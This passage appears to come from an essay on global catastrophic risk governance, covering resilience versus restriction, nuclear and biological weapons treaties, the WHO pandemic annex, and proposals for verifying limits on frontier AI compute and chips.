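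Kapoor and Narayanan make a more practical case. They regard restrictions on AI models as brittle because a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could undo them, and because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. They think governments that relied on restrictions would need ever more control over what people may publish. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence and want it to become central, with AI alignment as only one part of a broad portfolio.

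Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, writing for Harvard's Belfer Center, treat resilience as a form of deterrence. An attacker who expects a country to contain an outbreak and recover quickly has less reason to start one. This would not deter someone determined to kill whatever the consequences, but the preparations would still save lives. Their programme combines resilience with restrictions, including DNA screening and governance of biological AI tools.

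Restriction can still be useful even if the argument for resilience is sound. A few months' delay helps a great deal if defenders use it to repair their software, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release could give defenders that time. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) compares bans to the locks on a house, which are worth having even though they don't stop a determined burglar.

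Protective technologies have a political advantage. Sandberg notes that the unilateralist's curse becomes a blessing for protective projects, because a project can go ahead if just one funder sees its value. But deploying the technology can take more than one funder. For example, a charity that pays for a better lamp can't install it in every school. Mengesha argues that investment in resilience has diffuse benefits and concentrated costs, so society invests too little. Kapoor and Narayanan add that resilience requires many agencies and organisations to work together, whereas a president can act alone to restrict a few companies.

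### Defences that help attackers

Governments also have to know which technologies are protective. The Collingridge dilemma is that people can most easily steer a technology while it is new, when they know least about its effects. In the 1960s, Soviet censors saw no military value in the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, so they let him publish it. American engineers used it to design a stealth bomber.

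Choosing which technologies to develop first can be hard. In his original list, Bostrom recommended developing superintelligence early, because it could help with other dangers, as well as surveillance. Nielsen suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as protective. He also gives the example of President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. A country with such a shield would have less to fear from retaliation, so it might be more willing to strike first.

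Even a tool built for defence can serve attackers. Bengio and colleagues warn that software for finding flaws also helps people exploit them, and they cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology. AI safety research has the same difficulty. Researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make AI systems follow people's wishes, but it also made chatbots commercially successful, which drew more money into the AI race.

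Sandberg proposes choosing technologies whose protective effect is direct and easy to measure. A respirator meets this standard because it is almost no use for building a pathogen. Faster vaccine design is a less clear case because it requires a detailed understanding of how viruses evade immunity. A general-purpose AI system does not meet the standard because its effects depend almost entirely on who uses it and for what.

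### Dangers that defence doesn't cover

The approach suits dangers that must pass through something defenders can protect, such as indoor air or a computer network. It also has benefits even if no catastrophe occurs. Cleaner air could reduce ordinary influenza, and fixing software flaws could prevent ordinary crime, so a government can fund these measures without first settling whether the chance of extinction is 1 or 6 per cent.

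Some attacks may remain easier to carry out than to defend against. Bostrom concedes that his principle offers no lasting solution if destruction is still easier than protection once technology has fully matured. Eighty-one years after the first nuclear weapons were built, no country can reliably stop a large nuclear attack. Respirators and human vaccines would do little against mirror bacteria that spread through soil and killed crops.

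Defence could also come too late, especially against AI. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project expects AI to begin a cycle of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years and then quickly exceed the limits that Kapoor and Narayanan count on. Hospitals can't replace their computer systems in a few months, so if this forecast is right, their defences would be out of date before they had installed them. Kapoor and colleagues also expect organisations to change slowly, but they see this as a reason to start now.

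Resilience offers the least protection against concentration of power. The owner of the best AI might also own the best defences and refuse to share them. A society that relied on one company to find the flaws in its hospitals, banks and power stations would be safer from criminals, but would have given that company detailed knowledge of how to attack it.

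## International agreements and how compliance is checked

Even if a country cleans its air, stockpiles respirators and bans dangerous experiments, its people can still catch a pathogen that escaped from a laboratory abroad. The amount of international cooperation needed depends on the danger. According to the Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), one powerful country might deflect an asteroid alone, whereas preventing nuclear war takes cooperation by most or all countries. Climate change lies in between, because if a country with 2 per cent of the world's emissions refuses to cut them, the others can still deal with the remaining 98 per cent. A contagious pathogen released by that same country, however, could make the others' restraint useless.

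An agreement against such a danger has to define a breach clearly, give members a way to detect one in time, and make cheating a bad bargain. Suppose that a government expects to gain G from cheating and to lose L if others find out, and that d is the chance that they do. Cheating doesn't pay if

d × L > G

If a country would lose four times as much from being caught breaking a treaty as it would gain from the breach, any chance of detection above 25 per cent is enough to deter it. A treaty can also penalise countries that stay out. Members of the Montreal Protocol stopped trading the restricted chemicals with non-members, and eventually every country joined. But no penalty can undo an extinction, so for the worst dangers members must detect a breach before it causes harm.

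### Nuclear weapons

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan to end national control of the technology. An international authority would control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, on which the plan was based, argued that inspections alone would fail because a country could run reactors legally for years and then seize the plutonium. Under the report's proposal, a country would break the agreement by running any such plant, so inspectors wouldn't have to judge what the plant was for.

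Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States would give up its atomic bombs only once international controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before it accepted controls. The Soviet Union abstained when a UN commission voted on the plan that December, and it tested its own bomb in 1949.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. One of them concludes that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and warns that rivals will not accept any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. The order of steps in the plan made the Soviet suspicion reasonable. But a fairer plan might also have failed, because in August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb.

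The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament. Other members gave up the right to nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. By then the two superpowers could destroy each other. Hatz's review includes the argument that this made the treaty possible, because both now wanted to keep more countries from getting the bomb.

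The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance mainly by bookkeeping. For each plant, inspectors calculate

missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, could go missing within the margin of error. Inspectors therefore take stock more often than once a year and use cameras and tamper-proof seals to check that nobody has moved anything between visits.

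In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. In 2026 nine countries have them. This is only partly due to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because American military protection also gave countries such as Japan and West Germany less reason to want a bomb. South Africa secretly built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. Inspectors then compared its production records with the uranium it still had.

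Nuclear material accounting works only for material that inspectors know about. During the 1980s, Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme, partly at a site that inspectors visited regularly. They missed it because they had access only to what Iraq had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, the IAEA drew up an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places and take swabs for traces of uranium. Countries can choose whether to sign it.

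Inspectors detected North Korea's violations, but enforcement failed to stop it from building a bomb. They analysed samples in 1992 and found that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Military enforcement can also make checking harder. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran restricted inspections, and for months the International Atomic Energy Agency could not verify the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

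### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, in force since 1975, bans germs and toxins that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Because the definition depends on purpose, it covers pathogens that nobody had thought of in 1972. But inspectors can't see a purpose, and the equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. Counting the material doesn't help either, because bacteria, unlike plutonium, multiply. A milligram that doubles every hour becomes a kilogram in 20 hours.

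The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. At about the time it joined the convention, the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme under the cover of Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people.

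In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected the plant, but some Western scientists found the official explanation plausible, and none of them could go there to check. In 1992 Russia let in a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who interviewed victims' families and mapped where each victim had been on April 2. Most had been in a narrow strip extending about four kilometres downwind from the plant. Livestock had died farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

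An accident that killed dozens of people in a city of more than a million therefore remained in dispute for 13 years. The programme's full scale became known only through defectors and the collapse of the Soviet Union, and treaty designers cannot count on either to expose violations.

Negotiators spent six years on a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have required countries to declare certain facilities and accept international visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that the visits would miss secret programmes and expose commercial secrets and defensive research. The first objection has some force, since a government could move a small weapons project to an undeclared building.

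Experience with biological and chemical weapons suggests that inspectors can check compliance if they have enough access. In 1995, UN inspectors worked out that Iraq had imported about 40 tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. Iraq then admitted to having had a biological weapons programme. But Iraq had accepted the inspectors' powers only after losing a war. The Chemical Weapons Convention better addresses the worry that inspections would expose commercial secrets. Its inspectors have visited thousands of ordinary chemical plants since 1997, under rules that let companies cover up sensitive equipment.

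Members of the biological convention are trying again, through a working group that has to report to a review conference in 2027 on seven subjects, including verification. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes some progress in August on a body to review new science, but a continuing dispute over exports. Some countries want easier access to biological materials and expertise for peaceful uses, while others insist on their right to refuse transfers that could help someone make a weapon. The group had five days of negotiation left after the August session. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the group in December that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

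### Sharing dangerous pathogens

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which members adopted on May 20, 2025, deals with a different problem. A country that finds a new pathogen has good reasons not to report it or share samples. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, other governments banned flights from southern Africa within days. In 2007, Indonesia stopped sharing its H5N1 bird flu samples after a foreign company used one to develop a vaccine that Indonesia feared it couldn't afford.

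An annex to the agreement is meant to give countries a reason to share samples and genetic sequences quickly. In return, manufacturers in the scheme would make 20 per cent of their pandemic vaccines, drugs and tests available to the WHO, at least half of that free. The annex is still unfinished, and governments cannot put the agreement into effect until it is done (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

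Negotiators disagree about who should hold the samples and when manufacturers' obligations should begin. African governments want materials and data to stay with countries or regional centres, and want manufacturers to accept terms of access and sign a contract with the WHO before using them. The European Union has proposed a "hybrid" model. Both models would use binding contracts, according to *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026), but governments dispute whether the annex should contain the full contracts or only minimum terms. In September they were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential", including whether to have a list and whether to exclude influenza (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*).

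James Love, who runs the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, thinks the negotiators have chosen the wrong stage at which to enforce benefit-sharing. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (2026), he argues that a manufacturer may be able to get the same pathogen elsewhere, so it would be hard to prove that it had used a WHO sample. Governments have much more power over companies when a vaccine is authorised and sold, and could impose the duty to share at that point. In November, Pakistan, speaking for its region, answered a similar argument by saying that finding a sequence somewhere is no substitute for lawful access that countries can trace. Love's point seems stronger on enforcement, but Pakistan's matters more for trust, because a country that can't see what it gets in return may not send the next sample.

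After two weeks of talks that month, a co-chair reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Members now aim to finish by May 2027, a year later than planned (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026)). Compliance should be easier to check here than with secret weapons, because travellers from a country that hides an outbreak may soon fall ill abroad.

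### What inspectors could check in AI

Inspections have worked best when a dangerous project requires a scarce material and a visible facility, and when the main powers want the same outcome. AI development partly meets each of these conditions.

| | Scarce material | Visible facilities | Shared interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Reactors and large enrichment plants | Keeping other countries from getting the bomb |
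| Biological weapons | None, since microbes multiply | Few, since a weapons plant can look like a vaccine factory | Avoiding a weapon that could infect the attacker's own people |
| Pathogen sharing | Samples, until someone publishes the sequence | Hospitals and laboratories | Early warning, though poorer countries want vaccines in return |
| Frontier AI | Advanced chips, though a given model needs fewer each year | Large data centres | Keeping control of AI, though each power also wants to lead |

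Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier AI in ways that independent auditors could verify. Most proposals start by tracking advanced chips. Hatz describes "Chips for Peace", a proposal named after President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. Member countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and restrict supplies to countries that stayed out.

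In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to prevent superintelligence, proposed a much stricter draft treaty. It would cap training at 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach that cap.

Inspectors need to know what chips are being used for as well as where they are. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check. Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a log of the whole run. Inspectors would then pick chips at random and repeat short stretches of the logged training to see whether it produced the same fingerprints. If a secret run used 1 per cent of the chips in a data centre, inspectors who checked 300 chips would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one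 that was involved (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Inspectors would need access to a developer's most valuable secrets, and the developer would need to be confident that the inspectors wouldn't leak them.

Random checks can't find chips in a building that nobody has declared. A government with 3,200 hidden H100s would need two and a half years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, which gives informants and intelligence agencies time to notice. But if the computing power needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months as algorithms improve, the government could wait 11 months, then use the improved methods to reach the same performance in another 12. Members of a treaty would therefore have to keep lowering its cap on computing power.

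The most serious difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that the computing power needed to train a given AI model falls over time, while a bomb needs nearly as much plutonium today as it did in 1945. A stolen AI model, unlike a stolen bomb, can also be copied and run on any server powerful enough to hold it. Harmless and harmful uses are harder to separate for AI than for nuclear technology. Power stations can run on uranium that is not enriched enough for a bomb, but the same AI model may both write accounting software and attack a bank.

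Hatz lists further differences between AI and nuclear weapons, including the large role of private companies in AI and disagreement about its risks. The destructive power of nuclear weapons, by contrast, was clear after Hiroshima. Hatz still defends the comparison, partly because it is useful to learn which nuclear policies would fail for AI. That is a fair reason to study nuclear history, but it gives little support for copying the IAEA.

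Some strategists would rely on threats instead of inspectors. Dan Hendrycks and co-authors propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which a country that tried to dominate the world with superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage its data centres. This would give countries a reason to hold back even if they didn't trust each other. But rivals would still have to detect the attempt in time, and a country might respond to an attack on its data centres with missiles.

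### What governments have agreed on AI

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. It was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). According to the White House, the two countries also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. Xinhua, China's official news agency, reported the dialogue and the channel but called the technology AI (*China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026).

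A crisis hotline needs no inspectors, so rivals can set one up without much trust. The United States and the Soviet Union created theirs in 1963, after messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline helps only if the other side answers, and in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

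Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Thorbecke (2026) argues in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue.

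US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). "Involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a whole campaign in advance. In 2024, Xi and President Biden made a narrower and clearer commitment, to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

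The UN has focused on advice and discussion. In 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on how to govern it, neither of which can inspect a data centre. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) favours a system centred on the UN and argues that export controls leave less room for cooperation. Chinese institutions wrote most of the paper, and China would gain from weaker export controls. Still, a treaty without China would not cover one of the two countries that matter most.

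Governments have made the most progress on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. In November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, they decided to begin drafting rules. They still disagree about whether the rules should be binding, and the United States and Russia have resisted a binding treaty. The UN talks in Geneva work by consensus, so either country could block an agreement.

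Even a binding ban would be hard to check. An operator could switch a drone from human to automatic control with a software update, and an inspector who examined it the day before would have seen nothing wrong. Investigators might detect violations more easily after an attack, if the treaty required armies to record who approved each strike.

### The case against strong global institutions

To deal with technologies that a single country could misuse, Bostrom proposes global governance strong enough to hold every state to an agreement. Control of such an institution would be very valuable. A company with allies in a world AI agency could have its rivals' models banned everywhere, and a powerful government could use inspections as cover for spying.

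The IAEA's history offers some reassurance that an international agency can contradict powerful governments. In March 2003 the agency reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, although the United States, one of its largest funders, insisted that there was one. The agency was right, but it could not prevent the invasion. This limit on its power is some comfort to people who worry that such agencies will be too strong, though not to those who worry that they will be too weak. An AI agency could likewise only publish its inspectors' findings and leave enforcement to governments.

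Uniform rules also remove the chance to learn from other countries' choices. During COVID-19, governments could compare their own policies with those of countries that had closed schools for longer or hardly at all. They could not have done this if a world authority had set one policy for every country.

The value of letting countries set different rules depends on whether one failure or one success decides the outcome. Suppose ten groups of countries each set their own rules, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of getting them badly wrong. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one fails is 65 per cent. Diversity is therefore valuable when the world needs only one group to find a good vaccine or remain a free society, but dangerous when a single careless laboratory could infect everyone. A treaty can set a minimum standard for the few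 activities that threaten other countries and leave the rest to national governments.

The burdens can also be unfair. The five recognised nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament, and the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. But those five countries still hold nearly all of them, while most countries never had the option of keeping any. Some works in Hatz's review raise the same objection to clubs of advanced countries that would control AI chips, since countries outside the clubs could fall further behind.

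Defenders of such clubs reply that members can offer non-members benefits in return for restraint, as Atoms for Peace offered help with nuclear power. The terms would be hard to agree on. Negotiators on the pandemic annex have spent more than a year trying to agree on what manufacturers should give in return for a virus sample, and the benefits of AI are much larger and harder to divide than a batch of vaccine.
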